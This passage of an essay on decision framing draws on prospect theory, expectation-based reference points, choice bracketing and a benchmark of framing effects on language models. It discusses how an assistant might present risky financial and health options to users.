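A harder problem is that the same finances can be described by what a person can spend or by what they have invested. Brown, Kling and colleagues (2008), in *Why Don't People Insure Late-Life Consumption?*, studied how older Americans judge annuities, which pay an income for life in exchange for a lump sum. Respondents read about two retired men and said which had made the better choice. In one version, the man with the annuity could spend $650 a month for as long as he lived. In another, he had invested $100,000 in an account that earned $650 a month for life and would be worth nothing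 when he died. The other man had an ordinary savings account, described in the same two ways. When the descriptions were about spending, 72% of respondents preferred the annuity, compared with 21% when they were about investing.

Either version can change how risky the annuity looks without mentioning a gain or a loss. A buyer who thinks about wealth will notice that it takes almost 13 years of payments to get the $100,000 back, so the annuity looks like a bet on living a long time. A buyer who thinks about monthly spending sees an income that cannot run out, so the savings account looks like the risky choice because its owner may outlive the money. The two versions also drew attention to different facts, so some of the 51-point gap may reflect information rather than framing in the strict sense. Respondents were judging other people's choices, not spending their own savings.

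Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who sees final states as a way to avoid framing, because the choice of unit is itself a frame. An assistant could defend monthly spending as the better unit for retirement, since people save in order to spend later. But a user who wants to leave something to their children has good reason to care about how much is left when they die. Rubinstein suggests in a footnote that a "final consequence" may be whatever the person choosing sees as final in that context, and he points out that most people care about things that happen after they die.

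Health outcomes are even harder to describe this way. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether someone judging a public health policy should think about deaths from the disease in question, deaths from all diseases or deaths from any cause. A programme that saves 200 of 600 people looks important when compared with deaths from the disease, but very small when compared with all of a country's yearly deaths. A patient choosing a treatment could compare total years of life or years in good health. If a treatment prolongs life but causes lasting side effects, the two comparisons may lead to different choices.

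### A standard form, tested on models

An assistant can standardise probabilities more easily than it can choose a total. Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark shows how much standardising probabilities can achieve when the reader is a model. They wrote each of 240 scenarios with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each in gain, loss and neutral wording, which made 2,880 prompts.

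Switching between gain and loss wording changed the category of advice in 32.4% of matched cases. Only about 2% of those changes (0.63% of all cases) were direct reversals between yes and no, and the rest were moves into or out of "uncertain". The rate of changed advice ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models were not always more consistent, since GPT-5 changed its answer more often than GPT-4.1-mini. The wording affected the models' risk ratings most when an action had a 20% chance of success.

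The remedy was to rewrite the probability before the model gave its advice. Whether the user had mentioned a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the model received the same sentence, which gave a 60% probability that the action would lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it would not. In the smaller test, which used three models and 32 scenarios, 6.7% of recommendations still differed between the two wordings. Models gave different answers 7.1% of the time even when the same conversational prompt was repeated, so the wording had hardly any remaining effect. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves helped less, and the share of recommendations that differed fell only from 34.2% to 22.8%.

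These figures measure whether a model's advice is consistent, so a model that answered "no" to every question would have a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice. No users made decisions in the study, so the figures also can't show whether users choose as they would on reflection.

The standard form doesn't describe final states either. In one scenario, a user with $20,000 in savings is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup, which has a 60% chance of "a positive financial outcome". The rewritten sentence adds the 40% chance that this won't happen, but neither version gives how much the user could gain or lose. To describe final states, an assistant would have to find out whether failure would leave the user with $12,000 or more, and how much success would pay. Asking for these figures might help the user more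 than rewording the odds.

### Readers who convert the totals back

A reader who sees only totals can convert them back into gains and losses by comparing them with today's $20,000 or the sure $21,000. Most people probably will, because total wealth seems to have little effect on their choices.

The defence of stating totals is that it lets the reader choose the baseline. This is a modest benefit, but it prevents the assistant from steering every user towards the same baseline. It also suggests that totals are most useful when the change alone would hide something serious. For example, a loss of $8,000 can leave one user with $12,000 and another unable to pay the rent. Kahneman and Tversky's exception for possible ruin applies here, because a person in danger of losing everything is already likely to think about what will be left.

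### Small stakes inside large totals

Totals can also make a real difference look trivial. If the user has $500,000, A leads to $501,000 and B to $502,200 or $500,000, which look almost the same. Rubinstein suspects that when all the prizes in a choice are similar, people stop worrying about risk and choose the option with the higher average. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 might accept the same bet when its outcomes are shown as large, nearly equal sums. He offers this as a plausible guess, without an experiment.

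Describing totals makes differences look small, which may be welcome when the difference comes from risk. A user with $500,000 and logarithmic utility should value B at about $501,099, only about $1 below its average, so they have little reason to worry about the gamble. But it is dangerous to make costs look small. A $1,000 fee would cancel the whole sure gain from A, yet it looks like almost nothing when described as a drop from $500,000 to $499,000. A company with high charges would want its assistant to describe them that way. The assistant can avoid this by listing fees separately in dollars. A supporter of totals can accept that exception, because a fee that is sure to be charged is not a risk. The case for judging many small risks together is separate and depends on how the risks combine.

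### Disappointment as part of the outcome

If B turns out badly, the user ends the year with $20,000 and knows that A would have paid $1,000. That may feel worse than having $20,000 and never having had the choice. This matters because, as Tversky and Kahneman point out, a frame can change how an outcome feels. In the savings example, a feeling only as bad as losing another $136 would make B worth slightly less than a sure $21,000, so A would be the better option.

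Expected utility theory can include disappointment by treating "$20,000 after missing out" as a different outcome from "$20,000". But the assistant would then have to mention what the user missed, which brings back the baseline that the description was meant to remove. Treating every such feeling as part of the outcome also makes it hard to find any choices that are inconsistent. People who gained 500 after a bonus of 1,000 may feel different from people who lost 500 after a bonus of 2,000, although both end up 1,500 ahead. If that difference in feeling makes the outcomes different, the answers to the 1979 problems are no longer inconsistent.

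A supporter of totals can reply that the assistant should supply the financial figures and leave users to consider how they would feel about each result, since users know their own feelings better. This is sensible if users remember to do so, but a page of totals includes no reminder. Users who have never taken a gamble like B may also not realise how much a bad result would bother them.

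## Counting from what the person expected

An assistant can account for disappointment by describing each outcome relative to what the user expected. Option B's worse outcome then appears as a $1,000 shortfall from the expected $21,000. This default is appealing because it predicts how each outcome will feel as well as what it will pay.

Everyday experience supports the idea. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, begin with two workers who both receive a 5% raise, one of whom had expected 10%. The one who expected more is presumably less satisfied. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, add cases that a status quo baseline cannot explain, such as someone who misses a concert they had expected to attend and is disappointed without losing anything they owned. They also point out that in nearly all the experiments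 cited in favour of the status quo baseline, people probably expected to keep what they had, so the results fit either baseline.

Expectations can also change which option looks better. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) describes a person who has an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. Under the simplified rule, if the person counts from today's balance, the insurance is worth −110 and the risk −100, so going without is slightly better. But if the person has already budgeted for the $55, paying it counts as 0. Going without then either saves $55 or costs an extra $45, which is worth −17.50 on average, so insurance is better.

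### How the model values a gamble

Kőszegi and Rabin's model gives each outcome its ordinary utility plus a gain-loss term. For modest sums, ordinary utility is just the amount of money. The gain-loss term compares that amount with what the person expected, and multiplies any shortfall by λ. (A further parameter sets how much the gain-loss term matters overall. Here it is 1.)

A person can expect a set of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 is pleased to get more than $0 but disappointed to get less than $100. The model averages these two comparisons. If losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the average is ½ × 50 − ½ × 2 × 50 = −25, so the disappointment outweighs the pleasure.

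When people commit to a choice long before its outcome, as with most insurance, they have time to get used to it, and the choice itself becomes the expectation. Kőszegi and Rabin call the best option under this condition a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. Option B then works out as follows, counting the money it adds to the user's savings:

- Its ordinary utility is its average, 1,100.
- There is a one-in-four weight on receiving $2,200 and comparing it with $0, which contributes ¼ × 2,200 = 550.
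- There is an equal weight on receiving $0 and comparing it with $2,200, which contributes −¼ × 2 × 2,200 = −1,100.
- The remaining comparisons are between equal amounts and contribute nothing.

B is therefore worth 1,100 + 550 − 1,100 = 550. Option A is worth 1,000, because the user expects a sure payment and gets it, so there is no gain or loss to count. More generally, the gain-loss term lowers the value of a two-outcome gamble by p(1 − p)(λ − 1) times the difference between the outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one. For B, the reduction is ¼ × 1 × 2,200 = 550.

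Counting from a fixed $21,000 also favours A, but under that method a user who picks B still measures the result against A's $21,000. In the model, a user who has settled on B no longer expects $21,000, and is disappointed if they miss B's better prize.

λ also means something different here. Ordinary utility already counts gains and losses equally, so λ = 2 gives losses a total weight of 3 against 2 for gains, a ratio of only 1.5. Losses weigh twice as much as gains overall only when λ is 3, and B is then worth nothing. Above 3, the model implies that a person would turn down a free coin toss that pays $2,200 or nothing, to avoid the disappointment of losing. Kőszegi and Rabin defend this as an extreme form of a real tendency, and mention the suggestion that a small chance of release could make a prisoner's life worse. Even so, an assistant that ranked options by this formula could advise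 some users to turn down a free chance to win money.

### Plans that people carry out because they expect to

Sometimes people know a decision is coming but make it only shortly before the outcome. Their expectations are then already fixed when they choose. Kőszegi and Rabin call a plan a *personal equilibrium* if a person who has come to expect it would go through with it. In the savings example, with λ = 2, both options pass this test:

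| The user had expected | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B | The user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 700 | A |
| B | 300 | 550 | B |

Expecting a risk makes people more willing to take it. A user who expects A's sure $1,000 would see B as a gamble between getting $1,200 more and $1,000 less than expected, which lowers B's value to 1,100 + 600 − 1,000 = 700. A user who expects B would compare A's $1,000 with each of B's prizes, and see a gain of $1,000 over nothing but a loss of $1,200 from $2,200. This lowers A's value to 1,000 + 500 − 1,200 = 300.

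Shopping works the same way. With these parameters, a shopper who values a pair of shoes at $100 will do what they expected to do, whether that was to buy the shoes or not, at any price between about $67 and $150.

This makes it hard for an assistant to set a default, because matching the baseline to the user's plan would make A look better to one user and B to another, even if they had the same savings and the same λ. Kőszegi and Rabin select one plan by assuming that people choose the best plan they know they will follow. They call this the preferred personal equilibrium, and here it is A, at 1,000 against 550 for B. That helps a user who has not made a plan yet, but the model predicts that someone who already expects B would feel worse switching to A at the last minute than staying with B.

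The answer can also depend on when the choice becomes binding. If λ is 1.3, B is worth 935 to a user who commits early, so A is better. But a user who expects A and can still change the choice later will then value B at 1,050 and switch to it. The assistant would need to know both what the user expects and when the choice becomes binding.

### What the experiments found

The main evidence that expectations affect behaviour comes from an experiment with a tedious task. Abeler and colleagues asked students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 digits, for as long as they liked up to an hour. The students earned 20 cents per correct table, but had only an even chance of receiving their earnings. Otherwise they received a fixed payment, which was €3 for one group of 60 and €7 for another. A sealed envelope, opened after they stopped working, determined whether they got their earnings or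 the fixed payment.

A larger fixed payment gives students no ordinary reason to count more tables. But students who dislike getting less than they could have received can protect themselves by stopping when their earnings equal the fixed payment, since both envelopes then pay the same. On average, students stopped at €7.37 when the fixed payment was €3 and at €9.22 when it was €7. In the €3 group, 15.0% stopped at €3 and 3.3% at €7, compared with 1.7% and 16.7% in the €7 group.

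Students might have stopped at those sums just because the instructions mentioned them. To check, the researchers moved €5 from the attendance fee into both payments, so the cards read "5 euros plus acquired earnings" or "8 euros". The number 3 no longer appeared, but 13.3% of students still stopped at €3. In another version, the €3 was a possible bonus on top of guaranteed earnings. Stopping at €3 then gave no protection against disappointment, and only 3.3% of students stopped there.

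Later studies found less evidence that expectations matter. A replication with many more participants reproduced the effect only weakly. Heffetz and List, in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested whether expectations explain why people tend to prefer an object they already have. They treated a mug and a pen identically except for the chance that a participant would end up owning each one, and found no evidence that expectations alone produced any of that preference. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to vary people's expectations and found that it made no difference to how much they valued a good.

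In the newest test, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) attribute the mixed results to earlier researchers' mistaken assumption that everyone is loss averse. Some people are gain-seeking, with a λ below 1, and the model predicts that they will react to a change in expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so an average over everyone can hide the effect.

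Campos-Mercade and colleagues therefore estimated each person's λ first and changed expectations afterwards, in two experiments with 1,524 participants in total. In the first, 500 people in San Diego chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe at various rates of pay, some certain and some risky. The researchers classed people as loss averse if they offered to do less work when the pay was risky. Of the 453 people with usable choices, 70.6% were loss averse and 29.4% gain-seeking. Participants then chose how much to work when they had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a task and would otherwise receive either a fixed $20 or nothing. They chose to do about 26% more work when the chances were 45% for the $20 and 5% for nothing than when those chances were reversed.

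People who were more loss-averse reacted more strongly, as predicted, but the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking people also worked slightly more on average when the $20 was likely, which contradicts the model. In the second experiment, 1,024 people in Bonn each received an object such as a thermos or picnic mat and were asked whether they wanted to exchange it. In one condition, there was a 50% chance that they would have to exchange it whatever they chose. In this experiment, gain-seeking people reacted in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, as the model predicts.

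These experiments make it likely that expectations affect many people's behaviour, probably alongside other influences. They are much less useful for deciding how to describe options to a particular user. A gain-seeking user with a λ of 0.5, for example, would value B at 1,375 under the choice-acclimating version of the model, well above A. The assistant could not easily find out the user's λ. When Campos-Mercade and colleagues also measured λ with small lotteries, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with those from the transcription task and did not predict how people reacted to changed expectations.

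Counting zeros and swapping a thermos are also not much like choosing an investment. A closer match is the game show *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants hold a case with an unknown prize and can sell it for a sure sum. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study in which contestants turned down better offers after a few rounds of bad news, as they might if they were still comparing offers with what they had earlier hoped to win. But the experiment by Baillon and colleagues, which asked people to choose between risks directly, found little evidence that people judge outcomes against their expectations.

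### Optimists and pessimists

Two users with the same savings may expect very different things. Under the simplified rule, their expectations change which option the assistant would present as better:

| Expected year-end savings | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | B |
| $21,000 | 0 | −400 | A |
| $22,200 | −2,400 | −2,200 | B |

A is better for anyone who expects between $20,200 and $21,800, and B is better for anyone who expects less or more. The pessimist can take B without risking a loss. The optimist sees A as a certain loss and B as the only chance to avoid one.

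The assistant can reasonably describe the offer differently to the two users if they really will feel differently about the same result. But the different description is hard to defend if it comes from a passing mood or a bad guess. Describing offers this way could also work against people who have learned to expect little, since a poor offer would look like a gain to them.

Optimistic predictions seem to be common. In *When a gain becomes a loss*, Trueblood and Sussman asked online participants to imagine having various assets and debts and predict how both would change over a year. Among those whose imagined assets exceeded their debts, 82% generally predicted that the assets would grow and 79% that the debts would shrink. Participants also chose between two savings accounts. With $67,000 in assets, for example, they could invest half in an account that paid $670 in interest, or in one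 that paid no interest but had a 0.8% chance of an $83,750 prize. The two have the same average return. Treating each person's predictions as the reference point explained the choices best. Someone who expects their assets to grow by more than 2% can experience the sure $670 as a loss and become more willing to gamble.

Participants still chose the account that paid interest most of the time, and the sums were imaginary. In a separate survey of 4,606 people, predictions about future wealth were related to choices between a stock index and a bond, but a survey can't establish that the predictions caused the choices. Still, an assistant that counted from such predictions would describe guaranteed interest as a loss because the user had been too hopeful. It would do better to tell the user first that the prediction looks too high.

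### Expectations that the assistant creates

An assistant's forecast can change what the user expects, so the assistant could raise the user's hopes and then count from the higher figure. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a similar trick by car dealers, who promise a very low price, wait for the customer to get used to the idea of owning the car, and then raise the price. They add that the trick can backfire if the final price looks too bad compared with the promised one.

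As a safeguard, the assistant can ask what the user expects before giving any figures, and keep to that answer for the rest of the conversation. This only works if the user has an expectation to report. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the expectations that matter are those people hold after they first focus on a decision. Someone who has planned for weeks to buy shoes has expectations about the price, while someone who notices them in a shop window may have none until they see the price tag. Similarly, a user who first hears of Option B from the assistant may have no expectations about it yet.

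*Framing, Expectations and Reference Points* (März, 2016) reports an experiment in which a simple change in how a problem was framed changed when people first focused on it, and with that their reference point. So the way an assistant introduces a topic may influence the expectation it is trying to measure.

### Counting from a well-founded forecast

Many of these problems shrink if the assistant counts from what the user has good reason to expect. This is a natural variant of the model, since Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly predict their circumstances and their own choices. They also note that other theories of expectations could replace that assumption. Optimists and pessimists with the same finances would see the same baseline, and anyone could check how the assistant arrived at it.

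The experiments on effort also fit this variant quite well. Abeler and colleagues never measured what their students expected. The researchers knew only the true odds, which were simple, and the students could always see the possible payments on the screen. The results are therefore better evidence about people who have just seen an accurate forecast than about people with private hopes.

The assistant still has to decide what to forecast. It could predict what will happen if the user takes neither option, but then it is counting from the result of doing nothing, and that baseline doesn't need a theory of expectations. If it predicts what the user will have after choosing, it has to guess the choice it is supposed to help with. It could use the average result for similar savers, but that may be a poor guide to this user's prospects.

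Small differences in the forecast can also change which option is better. Suppose a user who takes neither A nor B will earn 2% interest and end the year with $20,400. Counted from that amount, A is worth 600 and B is worth ½ × 1,800 − ½ × 2 × 400 = 500, so A is better. At an interest rate of 1% the two options tie, and at any lower rate B is better. A bank could exploit this, so its assistant should use one published forecasting method for every product.

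The variant also loses some of the appeal of using expectations. A user who has been counting on $22,200 will be disappointed by $21,000, even if nobody had good reason to expect more. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly describe someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes beforehand that it isn't coming. The person believes the news at once but still feels the loss. A forecast therefore helps most when it comes early enough for the user to get used to it.

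If there isn't time for that, the assistant can give both figures. It could tell the user that a realistic forecast without A or B is $20,400, that A would leave $21,000, and that only B's better outcome would reach the $22,200 they expected. The user would learn that their expectation was too high and could decide how much the disappointment should count.

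## Showing the risk as part of everything the person faces

Option A is worth 0 and Option B is worth −400 when counted from the $1,000 the user had expected. That comparison treats the choice as the only risk the user will ever take. Most people take financial risks all the time, for example when they turn down a warranty or move their savings, and good results from some choices can make up for bad results from others. An assistant that brackets broadly would add B to the user's other risks and describe the possible results of the whole set. A final-state description also includes more than the single choice, but it mainly adds money the user already has rather than other risks.

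### Ten choices instead of one

Suppose the user will face the choice between A and B ten times, with independent results, and expects $1,000 each time. Ten A's pay exactly the expected $10,000, so they count as neither a gain nor a loss. Ten B's pay $11,000 on average, $1,000 more than expected, but there is a 38% chance that four or fewer pay out and the user falls short of $10,000.

The $1,000 average already includes each dollar of shortfall once. The simplified rule counts losses double, so it subtracts the average shortfall of $977 a second time. Ten B's are therefore worth 1,000 − 977 = 23, slightly more than ten A's. The same ten B's would be worth −4,000 if judged one at a time.

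| B's judged together | Average above the expected sum | Extra penalty for shortfalls | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | −400 |
| 5 | 500 | 781 | −281 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 977 | 23 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,114 | 886 |

The average grows in proportion to the number of choices, but the penalty grows more slowly because good results offset some of the bad ones. When λ is 2, ten choices are barely enough for the user to prefer B, and a user whose λ is above about 2.02 would still prefer ten A's. If λ is 2.25, ten B's are worth −221 and twenty are worth 607.

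*Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) applies this reasoning to a whole lifetime of choices. Rabin and Bazerman argue that people should nearly always take the option with the higher average payoff unless the worst outcome would be terrible. They consider extended warranties a mistake, for example, because buyers get only about 20% of their money back through claims. People who buy many such products because they can't afford a loss may even increase their overall risk, since they have less money left for an unexpected doctor's bill or an eviction notice.

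This is a strong argument because it doesn't ask anyone to care less about losses. Someone who accepts thousands of small, favourable and largely independent risks over a lifetime will rarely lose money overall, so even a person who hates losing money has reason to accept them.

### Combinations that nobody would choose

Judging risks one at a time can also lead people to a result that is worse whatever their attitude to risk. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices presented together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. When the stakes were hypothetical, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, the same pattern as in the disease problem. Adding up the two choices shows the problem:

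| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and gamble on the loss | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain and sure loss | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The popular combination has the same odds as the other but leaves people $10 worse off either way. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reports that everyone picked the better combination when Tversky and Kahneman showed them the totals.

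In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the problem with real stakes of up to £10. Of 53 participants, 28% chose the beaten combination. Another 45 people saw the totals for the four possible combinations, and none chose it. In a survey of American households with hypothetical stakes of up to $1,000, showing the totals cut the share from 66% to 6%. Showing them helped less in another problem, where 29% still chose a beaten combination, and Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain why.

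They also proved that almost anyone who brackets narrowly will make this kind of mistake in some pair of independent choices, picking a combination that is outright worse than another available one. The exception is a person with constant absolute risk aversion, who would give up the same amount to avoid a gamble even if every outcome were, say, $1,000 higher.

The simplified rule can illustrate the proof. An even chance of winning or losing $1,000 is worth 500 − 1,000 = −500, which is as bad as a sure loss of $250, so a user who follows the rule would accept a sure loss of $240 to avoid the gamble. Adding $1,000 to both outcomes makes the gamble an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. That is worth 1,000, so the user would choose it over a sure $990. A user who faces both choices and considers each separately ends up either $1,760 ahead or $240 behind. The opposite choices would have left the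 user $1,990 ahead or $10 behind with the same odds, so the user has given up $230 without reducing the risk.

Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that even a slight tendency to judge each choice separately can lead to such a mistake. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the result to people who combine only some of their risks, and adds that combining more makes the mistake easier to avoid. These results prove that costly pairs of choices exist, but Rabin and Weizsäcker did not investigate how often people face them in ordinary life or how much they lose as a result.

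Few people seem to bracket broadly without help. Ellis and Freeman had participants invest, divide money between other people, and shop for fictitious goods. Each decision came in several parts, and only the combined result affected the payment. Depending on the task, 40% to 43% of participants chose as narrow bracketing predicts, and 0% to 15% as broad bracketing predicts. After adjusting for how easily choices could fit each pattern by chance, they classed 73% of people as narrow bracketers, 14% as broad bracketers and 5% as somewhere in between.

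Ellis and Freeman suggest that narrow bracketing may be more a shortcut than a preference. People may not know how to combine their choices, or may not realise that doing so would benefit them. If so, an assistant that combined the choices for them would supply something they lack.

A user can bracket broadly without redoing the sums each time by adopting a *risk policy*, a standing rule for a whole class of choices. For example, a user might decide never to buy extended warranties, and the assistant could keep a running total of what the rule had saved and cost. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people are too cautious because they treat each problem as unique and separate it from future opportunities, but that their forecasts are too optimistic because they base them on their own plans. The two errors may partly cancel out, so an assistant that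 corrected only the caution could encourage some bad investments.

### What people do when they see the combined results

People are poor at judging combined risks by intuition. Rabin and Bazerman describe an experiment in which Benartzi and Thaler offered students 150 plays of a favourable gamble for real money. The whole series paid $6 on average, with only a 1 in 300 chance of a loss, but 49% of the students accepted. Their average estimate of the chance of a loss was 1 in 4. When they saw a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted.

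In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks after seeing long-term returns instead of one-year returns. The experiment with students is better evidence that a broad frame improves choices, because there the frame corrected a mistaken belief about the odds.

A broad frame can make people more willing to take good gambles and less willing to take bad ones. In an online experiment, 144 people chose between sure amounts and repeated gambles, some of which lost money on average. When they read only a description of the gamble and the number of plays, 42% took the losing gambles. When they saw the distribution of totals, 8% did. For favourable gambles, the share rose from 34% to 72%. In a follow-up experiment, showing every play as a block of coloured dots made no clear difference, so people apparently needed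 someone to add up the results for them.

More people accepted one of the favourable gambles when the picture left out totals with less than a 1% chance (77%) than when it included them (65%). An assistant that leaves out unlikely results to make a chart easier to read could therefore make some users more likely to take the risk.

How often investors see their results can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), participants who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. Beshears and colleagues later found no such effect when they used more realistic returns. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) ran a larger, preregistered experiment and found the effect in every version, including those with returns of +25% and −10%, compounding and longer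 investment periods.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Israel, where in 2010 the regulator banned retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than twelve months. Before that, funds prominently displayed one-month returns. After the ban, savers could still work these out from the longer figures, so the rule changed the display without removing the information.

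Shaton (2017), in *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior*, compared the retirement funds with Israeli mutual funds, which the ban did not cover. Trading in the retirement funds fell by 30% relative to the mutual funds, and savers stopped moving money in response to the latest monthly return. They also put more into riskier funds. A one-standard-deviation increase in a fund's volatility raised its monthly inflows by about 20% and cut its outflows by about 10%. Shaton roughly estimates that the new allocation would leave an average 30-year-old household with 10% to 20% more at retirement.

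Shaton doesn't claim that households chose badly before the ban or well after it. Some may have just paid less attention, since they also became less responsive to twelve-month returns. Taking more risk would bring them closer to what they want on reflection only if they would still choose it after seeing the monthly and yearly figures together. A saver who moved to a volatile fund because its bad months had become harder to see might leave it in the next crash.

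### Samuelson's objection

The best-known argument against relying on repetition comes from Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Samuelson offered colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused, saying the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, calculates that the 100 bets would pay $5,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson still considered the colleague's reasoning a fallacy. A longer series makes a loss less likely but increases the largest possible loss, in this case to $10,000.

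Samuelson proved that people who maximise expected utility must refuse a series of bets if they would refuse a single one at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Suppose the colleague has already taken 99 bets. Whatever the results, the colleague would refuse the 100th, so taking 99 is better than taking 100. By the same reasoning, 98 bets are better than 99, and so on down to none.

So if a user has good reasons to refuse one B at every level of wealth, an assistant shouldn't try to overcome those reasons by describing ten Bs. But that condition is hard to meet, and Samuelson warned that accepting a long series could be reasonable for someone who would accept the single bet once they were richer. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) gives general conditions under which people who refuse one bet will accept a long enough series.

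Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that the utility functions economists most often use do not meet those conditions. Under one of them, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, a person needs wealth of at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. So repetition makes a good bet less acceptable to some poorer people. But the figures also suggest that this kind of utility function doesn't explain why a user with $20,000 would refuse a single bet. Loss aversion is a more likely reason, and the simplified rule allows a person to refuse one bet and accept many.

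Stefánsson questions the proof on other grounds. The proof assumes that if the colleague would refuse the last bet whatever the results of the first 99, the colleague should also leave it out when choosing the whole series in advance. Stefánsson argues that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational has reason to reject this assumption, because the longer series turns out better whenever the last bet wins.

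A theory without that assumption can recommend refusing a bet viewed on its own but accepting the same bet viewed as part of a lifetime of bets, so we need a further reason to prefer one view. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that, on common assumptions, rational people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action. If so, a leading theory that permits more risk aversion gives almost the same advice as expected utility theory. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat theories that permit more risk aversion. The mathematics alone is therefore not enough reason for the assistant to take the long view.

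Samuelson's suggestion may be more useful to an assistant than his theorem. He thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would divide one risk into many small ones instead of adding 99 more. Similarly, an assistant could look for ten independent investments, each a tenth the size of B. Together they would be worth about 2 under the simplified rule, compared with −400 for a single B, and the user would not need to invest more.

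### Risks that do not cancel out

The tenfold calculation holds only if the results are independent. If one coin toss decides all ten B's, the user ends up either $12,000 above expectations or $10,000 below. That is worth −4,000, the same as judging the ten B's separately. Shares in ten technology companies could all fall together in a crash, so an assistant that wrongly assumed independence would make them look far safer than they are.

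Correlation between risks is also a reason to show them together, as long as the assistant includes the correlation. A user who works for a technology company and owns its shares could lose their job and much of their savings at the same time. A description of the shares alone would leave out that possibility.

Repeating a bet can't help a person who runs out of money and has to stop. A user who starts with $300 and keeps taking Samuelson's bet has a one in eight chance of losing it all in the first three tosses, and about a 24% chance of running out at some point in a long series. Rabin and Bazerman accept that small and medium risks don't cancel out a life-changing loss, and they recommend liability insurance for drivers even though it costs more on average than it pays. Before the assistant recommends going by the average, it should therefore check whether a bad run would leave the user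 unable to pay for essentials.

Even if the user faces B only once, it can be part of a larger set of risks. Suppose the user also has a pension fund with an even chance of ending the year $20,000 above or below what they expected. The user's combined position is worth −10,000 with A and −9,850 with B, so B is now better by 150. The pension fund determines whether the year ends in an overall gain or loss, because B is too small to change that. Ellis and Freeman argue more generally that nobody can avoid all other risks, so a broad bracketer will show little loss aversion over moderate sums.

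The argument works only for risks that are small compared with the others the person faces. The user's other investments can't absorb the loss of a house, and good luck with warranties can't make up for a failed operation.

### Who decides how far ahead to look

In the table of repeated choices, B is worse than A over five choices but better over ten. Whoever decides how many choices to include can therefore decide which option looks better. The user may also never receive another nine offers like B, in which case the assistant would be justifying B with choices the user will never face.

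Looking further ahead can also make people more cautious. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, if the years are independent. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) applied broad bracketing to such rare events in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*. The 30-year figure may help a homeowner who treats 1% as zero, but a fair description uses the same period for the risk and the cost. An insurer's assistant could instead put the 26% next to a yearly premium of $300 and leave out the $9,000 the homeowner would pay over the 30 years.

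Describing results over a long period also leaves out what happens along the way. Someone who takes one B a year for ten years will, on average, have five years in which it pays nothing. Rabin and Weizsäcker accept that it can be rational to judge risks separately if their results arrive at different times, because each result is news that can please or disappoint. This could apply to an investor who checks a balance every month, but it doesn't justify the choices in their experiment, where participants learned both results together.

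An assistant does better to choose the period based on when the user needs the money than on what makes a product look good. It could use two years for a tuition fund and the time until retirement for a pension, and show the range for a single year beside it. Shaton warns that ignoring the effects of display can give unwarranted power to whoever discloses the information. A company that earns more from risky funds would have a reason to show long periods, while one that earns more from trading would have a reason to show short ones.

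### What an assistant could combine

An assistant with access to a user's finances could add up account balances, debts, investments and insurance policies, since all of them have a monetary value or price. It could point out that three funds hold the same shares, or that the user is paying to insure a phone they could easily replace. It could also estimate how B would change the range of year-end totals, if it had reasonable odds for the main risks and some evidence of how those risks are correlated.

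Future earnings are harder to include. Whelan suggests counting their present value as part of a person's wealth, which would make many users look better able to bear a loss. But future earnings depend on the user's health and employer and can't cover this month's rent, so the assistant should show them separately from savings.

The assistant also can't see investments that nobody has offered yet or, usually, a partner's accounts. Even with complete records, it has no common unit for money, health and family life, so it shouldn't present a good return on shares as offsetting a medical risk. Combining only the financial risks is still worthwhile, because larger groups of risks leave less room for the mistakes that Rabin and Weizsäcker identified.

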